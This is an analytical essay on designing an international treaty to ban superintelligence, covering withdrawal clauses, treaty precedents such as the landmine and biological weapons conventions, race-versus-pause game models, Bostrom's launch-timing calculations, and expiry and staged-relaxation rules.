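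When one great power leaves a treaty, its rivals often withdraw or suspend their participation too. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, in 2020, and Russia left in 2021. In 2007, Russia suspended its participation in a treaty limiting tanks and other conventional forces in Europe. It withdrew in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended their own participation. In a coalition led by the United States and China, each government would have good reason to treat a withdrawal notice from the other as the end of the ban.

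### Leaving because a neighbour never joined

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so. Its parliament had voted for the withdrawal in July 2024. Supporters argued that Russia, which never joined, was using these weapons in Ukraine, and that Lithuania needed every available means of defence. Twelve days after Lithuania left, the defence ministers of Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Poland jointly recommended also leaving the Ottawa Convention, the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which no state had left before. Finland then announced the same intention. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026.

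None of the five complained that another member had cheated. Russia was outside the treaty both when they joined and when they left, but their estimate of the danger it posed had changed. An AI agreement could come under similar pressure if a state outside it began to catch up with the members. Finke thinks every state able to host frontier AI development would probably sign, but plans for this more pessimistic case.

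These five exits from the landmine ban came after roughly 4,000 member-years, counting one for each member in each year, or about one exit per 800 member-years. That average is a poor guide to the risk of withdrawal because all five exits came within two months and from one region. A shared threat can push several members out together after decades in which nobody leaves.

The convention survived and had 162 members after Lebanon joined in May 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. The departures were slow to have a practical effect because members have to destroy their stockpiles. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, and withdrawal restored its right to own mines but did not replace the ones it had destroyed.

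The Ottawa Convention does not let a state's withdrawal take effect while that state is in an armed conflict. Ukraine, which was fighting a Russian invasion, announced in 2025 that it would leave. It then declared that it was suspending the treaty for itself, which the text does not provide for. The withdrawal rule kept Ukraine a formal member but did not make it comply with the ban.

### Cheating instead of leaving

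No state has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 parties according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, or from the Chemical Weapons Convention. States stay even though they can leave either treaty on about three months' notice and surrender nothing. Part of the reason is surely that few governments want to be seen with such weapons. A government that does want them can also remain a member and break the rules.

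The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and remained a member while building up a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989, three years before Yeltsin admitted to it. Soviet leaders could have lawfully left the treaty at any time, but staying served them better because the other members kept observing the ban and had less reason to revive their own programmes.

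Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Investigators from the treaty's enforcement body later found that Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Syria did not withdraw from the treaty.

The absence of withdrawals is therefore weak evidence that a ban is working. It may even be a sign that the ban is easy to violate, as the biological weapons ban was because it had no inspectors. MIRI's agreement would require chips to be counted and inspectors to be stationed in data centres. If this made secret projects harder, a dissatisfied member would have more reason to leave openly, and the exit clause would matter more than it has in the treaties it comes from.

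### MIRI's Article XV

Scher and colleagues give their agreement unlimited duration and the usual extraordinary-events clause, with twelve months' notice for withdrawal. They also add duties that, they note, go beyond the withdrawal terms they could find in earlier treaties. During the year of notice, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or operate dangerous AI after it withdraws. It must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips. The treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has very similar terms in Article XV.

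The closest precedent may be a 2009 Security Council resolution that encouraged countries exporting nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back from a buyer that left the NPT. MIRI's version is much stricter, because it would also take chips that the departing state had itself designed, made and paid for.

A state that has left can also still face what the draft calls protective actions. If credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence, members may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, normally after trying sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. Members promise not to regard such measures as aggression, but a state that has left is no longer bound by that promise. A treaty cannot authorise force that the UN Charter forbids, so the draft appeals to the right of self-defence and extends it to pre-emptive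 action, which many governments do not accept as lawful.

These terms would probably work best against states of moderate strength. Article XV does not suspend an Executive Council member's veto once it has given notice of withdrawal. If the United States or China withdrew and refused to give up its chips, it could veto a council finding that it had broken the agreement. The other country could still take protective action on its own, but that would mean attacking a nuclear power.

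The draft also omits a standard safeguard. The NPT and the two weapons conventions require a withdrawing state to explain its reasons and inform the Security Council, while Article XV requires only notice to the Coalition Technical Body. A duty to publish the evidence would be a small burden. If a government believed that a rival had a secret project, or that superintelligence had become safe, the other members would then have a year to examine the claim.

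Scher and colleagues mention several ways of making withdrawal physically difficult, though they leave them out of the draft itself. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters, allowing either side to shut down the other's permanently. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Members could also place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. These measures would not depend on a departing state's cooperation. But ordinary AI services would run on the same chips, so either government could threaten to disable the other's hospitals and banks in a trade dispute.

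### Four months or twelve

Finke recommends a notice period of four months, so that members can leave in time to stay ahead of a state outside the agreement that had been well behind. In Finke's scenario, this state obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the agreement before that state finishes building. Finke assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre takes twelve months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four.

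The result depends on the size of the limit. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is so low that about a thousand H100 chips could reach it in a month. An outsider might install that many in an existing building within weeks, and by the same reasoning the notice period would be weeks. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's progress. With good monitoring of chip sales, they would see the danger earlier and could accept a longer notice period.

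The two proposals differ mainly because they protect different states. Finke's four-month period protects a member that has to respond to an outsider, while MIRI's twelve months protect the remaining members by giving them time to remove the departing state's chips, bargain with it or prepare for the worst. If the main danger is a race among the leading powers, the longer period is better. Finke accepts part of this reasoning, and would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

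A treaty could set different notice periods for different cases, such as twelve months in general and four when a majority of members agreed that an outsider was close to the limit. Drafters could also forbid early exits, as the Paris Agreement on climate change did by barring notice of withdrawal in its first three years.

### Does a costly exit keep states out?

The main objection to terms like MIRI's is that governments will not join an agreement that includes them. A state that sees a 20% chance of one day wanting to leave must treat joining as a 20% risk of losing its chips. The potential loss is greatest for countries with the most chips, above all the United States, whose membership is essential to the agreement. A country with no large clusters would surrender nothing, so these terms would not discourage it from joining.

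How much this objection matters depends on how dangerous a government thinks the alternative is. If it believes that an unrestricted race has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a clause that might make it lose some data centres matters little. If its main reason to join is to please an ally, the same clause may be enough to keep it out. Under strict exit terms, the states that join would therefore tend to be those that take the danger seriously, while doubtful states would stay outside, where the agreement has no inspectors. That is a serious drawback for a ban that must cover every capable state.

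Finke also warns that a member is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom, and thinks this would happen readily if the agreement could not physically halt its members' AI development. Ukraine's conduct under the landmine ban supports this warning. The Soviet case is evidence against it, because the Soviet leadership cheated despite having an easy exit. A state leaves openly when it wants to use or display what the treaty forbids, as Russia's five neighbours did to deter an invasion. It cheats when secrecy is an advantage, and secrecy would greatly benefit a project to build superintelligence before anyone else. Making exit easier would therefore do less to prevent cheating on an AI ban than on a landmine ban, while good inspections would help with both.

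Strict conditions on withdrawal also lose their justification if the danger passes. Requiring a departing state to surrender its chips makes sense while superintelligence would be uncontrollable. But Article XV would still require this of a state that left after thirty years because a single council member refused to lift a ban that nearly everyone else considered unnecessary.

### When one government changes its mind

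Some supporters of a ban think few states would want to leave. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a government which understood the threat would have no more reason to build superintelligence than to start a nuclear war. Aaron Scher contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. North Korea gained a usable weapon by leaving the NPT, but a state that left an AI ban and built a system it could not control would gain nothing.

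The website concedes that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might go ahead. It answers that the evidence does not support those odds, and that an alliance of major powers could deter such a leader by force. But a ban is supposed to produce safety research. If that research succeeds even partly, estimates of the risk will fall, and they will fall faster in some governments than in others.

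Roussel and colleagues' May 2026 model of racing and pausing can be used to work out what would follow a withdrawal. In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. A state also gains speed if it races while the other pauses.

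The model gives two thresholds for C. Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), P the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and σ the technological uncertainty, which makes the more capable state's victory less certain. The speed gain is B = (1 − s)/σ. A state should pause, provided its rival also pauses, if:

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

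It should pause even against a rival that races if:

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1

For two equally capable states, so that P is one half, the formulas give these values:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses: C above | Pause even if the rival races: C above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, 15% risk, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but the loser keeps 30% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Same as the first row, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
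| Same as the first row, but a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each state prefers to do what the other does, so a pause lasts only as long as they trust each other. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, contrary to the common view that every state must race. This result depends on how governments value a catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

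When one state is ahead, the two may differ on when to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. Under the first row's assumptions, it would pause whatever its rival does once C exceeds 1.4, but the state behind would keep racing against a paused leader until C reached 3.6. This suggests that the weaker of two capable members may be more likely to leave, because it might close a gap during the leader's pause that it would probably not close if both raced.

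The model assumes that both states hold the same beliefs and decide only once, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. Its formulas can still show how one state's change of mind could end a ban. Suppose two equal states both put C at 2 and the risk at 15%. Their C is above the threshold of 1.6, so the pause holds. One government then reads encouraging research and lowers its estimate of the risk to 5%. Its threshold rises to 2.9, and it now prefers to race even if its rival pauses. The rival still puts the risk at 15%, but its C of 2 is far below the 8.9 at which it would pause alone, so it races too and the ban ends.

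A long notice period could prevent this. In the example, the optimistic state gains from leaving only because it gets a head start on a rival that is still pausing. Its expected result is 0.5 if both pause and about 0.38 if both race, so it should stay if it expects its rival to be ready to race when the notice ends. The rival would be much more likely to be ready after twelve months of continued inspection than after four.

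But the model's assumptions favor the pause. When both states pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence safely in the end, and each has an even chance of being that state. A state that expects a ban to be permanent has no such prospect. If it valued a permanent ban at only 0.2, it would prefer the race, which is worth 0.38, and would leave even without a head start. The more votes it takes to lift a ban, the more likely a member is to conclude that withdrawal is the only way out.

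## The cost of a ban that outlasts its reason

States that stay in a treaty face a different danger, that the ban will continue after superintelligence has become safe. Supporters of strict lifting rules tend to see this as a small mistake that members can correct at the next review. Critics reply that it can be as irreversible as lifting a ban too early. A later vote to lift the ban cannot help people who die of cancer or dementia during a needless delay, and if the vote never succeeds, every later generation loses too.

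In the earlier example of a fifteen-member council, a unanimity rule kept a safe technology banned for 27 years on average. About 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to about 1.7 billion over 27 years. If superintelligence could have saved only one in twenty of them, the needless delay would have led to more than 80 million deaths, about as many as in the Second World War.

### The risky operation

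Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. The surgery might kill the patient, but so will the disease. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive today, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, launching now is better than never launching when:

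(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

This result comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. The threshold also falls if people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's formulas give about 44%.

Governments can also wait and launch later. In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delay that maximises expected years of life:

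| Yearly cut in risk from research | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only if the starting risk is high and research makes slow but real progress, because a short delay is enough when research is fast, and waiting isn't worthwhile when it is very slow. The exact figures are sensitive to assumptions such as the discount rate. A 3% rate lengthens the best delay in the top right corner from 14 years to 76.

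Bostrom then assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. Under this assumption, the best plan in many cases is to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it. A ban on development would stop work before safety research reached its most useful stage. But this plan requires developers to keep a finished superintelligence contained while they study it, and a single failure might be irreversible.

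In Bostrom's model, imperfect safety tests improve the outcome. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cut the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, while the risk rises slightly. People gain in both cases because safe systems come out sooner and dangerous ones later. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. They would lose that ability if hardly any proposal to lift a ban could meet the required conditions.

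Most critics object to the narrow moral view. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that the model leaves out living people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world to continue. Another reader pointed out that a superintelligence loyal to a few owners could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, an outcome worse than any in the model. Bostrom replied that the paper examines one moral view among several, and that governments in practice spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances, though Bostrom warns that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

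### What permitted AI could still deliver

Recent AI results give some idea of what a ban might prevent. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Google DeepMind's hurricane model forecasts three days ahead as well, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead, AFP reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

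A ban limited to superintelligence would probably leave both specialized and general-purpose models legal, but a low compute cap would affect them differently. GraphCast, an earlier weather model from Google DeepMind, took about four weeks to train on 32 of Google's AI chips. That is at most about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of MIRI's cap of 10^24. AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting protein shapes, needed even less. General-purpose models are much larger. DeepSeek-V3, which is far weaker than the Claude model behind the Riemann proof, took about three times MIRI's cap. Under that cap, people might keep using existing general-purpose models, but for some time nobody could train a new one as capable.

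Nobody knows how much medical progress would require superintelligence. Specialised tools can already help design drugs, while a cure for ageing may need much more capable systems, or may be out of reach even for them. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach patients worldwide. Some cures developed by superintelligence would face the same delays.

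A ban on superintelligence loses only the benefits that permitted AI and ordinary research don't deliver without it. Bostrom gives an example in which medicine will reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then do existing people no more harm than a wait of under ten years at today's death rates. Governments that want a long ban therefore have a good reason to fund medical research and the specialised AI that supports it.

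### How many years of delay safety is worth

Bostrom's timing model can be used to find the longest delay worth accepting for a given reduction in risk. Suppose a delay of t years would reduce the chance of extinction from p to q. Launching now gives existing people 1,400 × (1 − p) expected years of life. Waiting gives them 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) years before the launch, plus 1,400 × (1 − q) years for the share e^(−t/40) who survive to see it. The two are equal when:

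t = 40 × ln[(1,400 × (1 − q) − 40) / (1,400 × (1 − p) − 40)]

If the delay reduces the risk from 10% to 1%, the fraction is 1,346 / 1,220, and t is 3.9 years.

How much is lost when a ban lasts too long depends heavily on whether future people count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that each second's delay in settling our cluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still concludes that preventing extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

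That figure assumes that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. If other dangers instead carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, which a safe superintelligence would remove, the longest acceptable delay is ln[(1 − q) / (1 − p)] / 0.001 years. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) imply a similar risk from dangers other than AI, totaling about 9% a century.

| Fall in the chance of extinction from AI | Only existing people count | Future people count, no other dangers | Future people count, other dangers of 0.1% a year |
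|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 9% | 5.5 months | 11 million years | 11 years |
| 10% to 5% | 2.2 years | 53 million years | 54 years |
| 10% to 1% | 3.9 years | 91 million years | 95 years |
| 50% to 10% | 25 years | 444 million years | 588 years |

In the third column, the value of the future is spread evenly over a billion years. The fourth column is more realistic and still supports much more patience than the second. Yet even people who care about all future generations should not accept an endless delay for a small gain in safety.

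The second column probably overstates the harm of delay. Bostrom's model gives everyone the same constant risk of death, about 2.5% a year. The actual death rate is about 0.8%, because most people with 40 years left will not die soon. At that rate, reducing the risk from 10% to 9% is worth a delay of about a year and a half, and reducing it from 10% to 1% is worth a delay of more than a decade.

In the two-error decision rule, wrongly lifting the ban would then be at most about 130 times as bad as keeping it for one needless year, or about 40 times with Bostrom's death rate. The ratio of 100 used in earlier examples is therefore reasonable even for someone who cares only about people now alive, if superintelligence would extend their lives by centuries.

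### When a temporary ban never ends

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. A ban that permanently prevented a safe superintelligence from being built might fall into the second category. If so, the chance that the ban never ends belongs in the same calculation as the chance of extinction.

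Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing extinction if developers build it now and a 1% chance if they build it after a ban. A ban that is certain to end raises the chance of a good future from 90% to 99%. If the ban has a probability s of never ending, and a permanent ban rules out a good future, the chance of a good future is (1 − s) × 99%, which is below 90% once s exceeds about 9%. A ban with a 10% chance of becoming permanent would then do more harm than good.

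Many people will reject this comparison's assumption that a world without superintelligence is no better than a dead one. Under a permanent ban, people could go on living worthwhile lives for a very long time, and they might settle other planets using less capable machines. The better such a world would be, the more acceptable it is to risk a ban becoming permanent.

It is hard to judge how likely a ban is to become permanent. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through legal limits with no predictable end. Those limits could still end eventually, so this is not an estimate of the chance of a permanent ban. Barnett writes that governments could adopt an open-ended ban, keep extending a temporary one, or regulate so strictly that development becomes impossible in practice.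 American nuclear power is an example of the last of these. New plants are legal, but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators can keep adding requirements.

Barnett's example of an extended moratorium is Germany's response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The government announced a three-month moratorium, which became part of a complete exit from nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023. But Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power about a decade earlier, so the moratorium restored an old policy. Barnett also cites the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which is a poor example because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty that banned most tests. Other moratoria, including the one on recombinant DNA, ended fairly soon. These cases show that a temporary ban can last, but they are too few and too different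 to estimate the probability that one will.

Barnett's account of why an AI ban might last is more persuasive than the examples. If developers must prove that a system is not hiding its intentions, they may fail for decades. Meanwhile, hardware and knowledge may accumulate, so lifting the ban would cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Members would have good reason to fear that jump, and each extension of the ban could make it larger.

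Bostrom adds that a launch could keep being postponed because of who decides. Old and seriously ill people gain most from an early launch, while healthy people with decades ahead of them can wait. If the officials in charge are always healthy people with decades ahead of them, each new generation of officials may postpone the launch for its own sound reasons. Competition would normally prevent this, but an international body with wide discretion over timing might have no competitors.

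Matthew Barnett also questions whether a very long delay would leave the future as valuable as before. Bostrom's 2003 calculation assumes that people a million years from now would build a civilisation as good as the one we could build soon. Anyone who thinks human values are so fragile that a slightly flawed AI could ruin them should also worry about a million years of cultural and biological change.

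### Slower growth and other dangers

A ban can also prolong humanity's exposure to the dangers of other technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a world in which each level of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe. The total risk is the sum of each level's yearly risk multiplied by the years spent there. If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.2% a year and lasts a century, the chance of catastrophe is about 18%. Doubling the speed of progress shortens the stage to 50 years and lowers the chance to about 10%. If progress stops during that stage, catastrophe is certain in the long run.

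Faster growth also helps because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk can therefore rise at first and then fall, as pollution has in many countries. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

This is a good argument against halting all technology, but a weaker one against banning superintelligence. The basic model speeds up every technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise argues that directing research towards safety for several years could be valuable if transformative AI is close.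 A ban on superintelligence is selective in the same way, but it becomes harmful if superintelligence turns out to be the main protection against pandemics or war.

The danger of superintelligence also lies mainly in creating it, whereas the danger in the basic model comes from living with technologies that already exist. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the newer paper's point about this difference, which is that permanent stagnation can reduce the danger of risky experiments by avoiding them, while faster growth that only brings them forward leaves their total risk unchanged. 2PM nevertheless concludes that slowing down usually increases the overall danger. That does not follow for a technology whose first launch might be fatal, because delay makes the launch safer if researchers use the time well.

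### Surveillance and state power

The powers that governments acquire to enforce a ban could outlast it. Matthew Barnett argues that sustaining an AI ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Governments cannot get rid of tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban might gain far more than a tax haven does. As training became cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more people. Barnett quotes Bostrom's scenario in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones that sends recordings to monitoring stations. The political differences that remain between eastern and western Germany show that institutions of this kind can have lasting effects.

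One reader of Barnett's essay replied that people and governments would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. That may be true of democracies, but about a quarter of the world's people already live under closed autocracies.

MIRI's answer is to monitor chips instead of people while only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The agreement it proposed in November leaves small clusters of chips unmonitored, so inspectors would have no reason to enter homes or most businesses. International nuclear inspectors already work in more than 180 countries without watching ordinary citizens. MIRI's supporters also argue that restricting research early avoids much harsher controls later. In their research agenda for MIRI, Barnett and Scher list a permanent authoritarian regime among the dangers of continued AI development, since whoever controlled a superintelligence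 could hold more power than any past government.

This is a good answer for the first years of a ban, when large training runs still need conspicuous data centres. It is less convincing about research. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but governments that restrict work on algorithms have to watch what scientists study and publish. They could use the same powers against critics. A treaty can reduce this danger by publishing the list of forbidden topics and letting researchers appeal to independent courts, but these protections would mean little in a country without such courts.

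### When waiting becomes more dangerous

A ban may also weaken with age, as the compute cap does. In 2023 Matthew Barnett estimated that 10^24 FLOP cost about $1 million, and suggested that training with that much computation might eventually produce human-level AI. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and by one estimate, better algorithms halved the computation needed for computer vision every nine months. If both trends continued for ten years, the equivalent of a million-dollar training run would cost about $6, and no inspectorate could police training that cheap.

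MIRI's draft restricts both chip development and research for this reason. If the restrictions stopped chips from getting cheaper and limited efficiency gains to 20% a year, the million-dollar run would cost about $160,000 after ten years and $26,000 after twenty. The ban would remain enforceable for much longer, but a criminal group or a small company might eventually afford a run that had once required a large laboratory.

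*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) implies that members should delay a launch as long as another year of research reduces the launch risk by more than the year of waiting adds. If research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year and each year of waiting adds a 0.1% risk, they should wait until the launch risk is about 1%. If secret projects raise the yearly risk of waiting to 1%, they should launch once the launch risk is down to about 9%. Launching earlier for this reason makes sense only if a carefully built superintelligence would protect people against the secret projects. If so, a fixed requirement of near-certain safety could leave the first launch to the least careful developer.

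### The reversal test

People may also keep a ban simply because they are used to it. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity, they should explain why the present level happens to be best. Applied to voting rules, the test is whether someone who wants a three-quarters majority to lift a ban would also want three quarters to start it.

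Supporters of an asymmetric rule can argue that governments can undo a mistaken ban but perhaps not a mistaken launch, but this holds only while members can lift the ban. If a ban is nearly impossible to end, starting one is nearly irreversible too, and supporters should want strong evidence before doing so.

The more someone thinks a ban would reduce the risk of extinction, the greater the chance they can accept that it becomes permanent. Suppose a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks a ban would cut the risk from 10% to 1% can accept up to a 9% chance that it never ends, while someone who thinks it would cut the risk only from 2% to 1% can accept about a 1% chance. The second person can still support a ban, but only one that members can easily lift.

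By the same test, critics who demand proof of danger before governments impose a ban should explain why a company needs less proof of safety before it launches superintelligence. The deaths that a launch might prevent are a serious reason, but even in Bostrom's model they do not justify accepting every risk.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, which governments could use during a long ban. A government would imagine that no treaty exists and that a technical obstacle has prevented superintelligence for thirty years. Researchers then remove the obstacle, and the evidence on safety is the same as what treaty members have now. If the government would not vote for a ban in that world, it should suspect that it is keeping the present one out of habit.

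## Expiry dates and staged relaxation

An expiry clause ends a ban on a set date unless the members renew it, which gives some protection against keeping the ban out of habit. Staged relaxation loosens a ban in steps instead of lifting it in a single decision. Finke proposes a design that uses both.

### Finke's four criteria

Finke's hypothetical agreement between the NATO states and China would cap the computation used to train AI. A few countries outside the agreement have a much weaker but still significant ability to develop advanced AI. The United States starts about seven months ahead of China. The members fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but they also expect unrestricted development to bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth. No member can shut down another's chips, so compliance depends mainly on reputation.

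Finke uses four criteria to judge possible conditions for loosening the cap. Accuracy is how closely a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper or someone tries to prolong the ban. Verifiability is whether all members can tell, from evidence they trust, that the condition holds. Preservation of sovereignty is whether a member that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

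Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict because progress in safety research matters a great deal but is hard to measure. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, but this order depends on what governments believe. Governments that see a grave danger will tolerate more intrusion, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did when they accepted unprecedented international inspections, while those that expect large benefits will care more about accuracy, because an inaccurate condition could delay a safe technology.

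Finke scores seven kinds of condition:

| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Few or no AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| A fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
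| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions written later | Not scored | High | Not scored | Medium |

Preparedness includes the expert councils and proof-based tests discussed earlier, as well as a society's ability to cope with advanced AI. Each government might, for example, have to submit a plan for dealing with job losses and international tension.

Some of the scores are debatable. Finke's text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, but the table rates it as medium. A medium score for the accuracy of counting incidents also seems generous, because Finke considers a lack of incidents only weak evidence of safety.

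Finke does not add up the scores, but a rough total depends on the weight given to each criterion. Suppose low, medium and high are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and the four criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order. Better preparedness then comes first with 23 points out of 30, and a fixed end date ties with having no condition at 19. If the criteria count equally, the fixed end date comes first with 9 points out of 12. An end date therefore appeals most to governments that value clear rules and familiar treaty terms as much as getting the decision right.

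### Five years to agree on conditions

Finke recommends starting the restrictions at once and ending the agreement after five years. During that time, a new organisation would draft the relaxation conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the members accepted the conditions, the agreement would move to its next phase. If they could not agree, they could extend it by two years or end it. Any member could also withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events.

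The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose members committed to research and left binding limits to a later agreement, the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, Finke would impose the limits first and postpone only the conditions for loosening them. The organisation could then observe how safety research progresses under the limits before setting those conditions. It would have no treaty to copy, because none of those Finke surveyed sets criteria for ending the whole agreement once its purpose is achieved.

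The whaling countries learned only after the ban had begun that it could not end without an inspection scheme. Members of Finke's agreement would also sign without knowing the final conditions, but they could refuse those conditions, and the restrictions would end if nobody found an acceptable version. Finke argues that this protects governments from conditions that are too strict or too lax.

However, unanimity is hard to reach. NATO has 32 members, so 33 governments would have to accept the conditions. If each had an independent 2% chance of refusing, the chance that all would accept is 0.98^33, or 51%. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could decide instead. If only the United States and China had to agree, the chance would be 96%.

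A two-year extension would also loosen the ban unless members lowered the cap. If efficiency triples every year, as assumed earlier, then after seven years a developer at an unchanged cap could match results that originally took about 2,200 times as much computation.

Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with a race, but might not be long enough. Nobody knows how difficult aligning superintelligence is, and governments would probably want years to work on other problems even if alignment turned out to be easy. They therefore prefer an agreement that permits a long halt and lets leaders shorten it later.

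One argument for a short pause is that AI systems may soon do much of the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems might not solve the safety problem quickly, or might be unreliable assistants, and that more capable systems would be dangerous to build. If they are right, a five-year term could end just as governments were learning how much work remained.

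### What happens if nobody acts

A deadlock keeps restrictions in place under an open-ended ban but lets them lapse under an expiry clause. This difference can matter more than the size of the majority required for a decision.

Take again the council of fifteen in which each member has an independent 30% chance of wrongly wanting to end a ban on a dangerous technology. If everyone votes, the chance that the ban ends is:

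| Votes required | If members must vote to lift the ban | If members must vote to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 28% |
| 12 | 0.009% | 70% |
| 15 | about 1 in 70 million | 99.5% |

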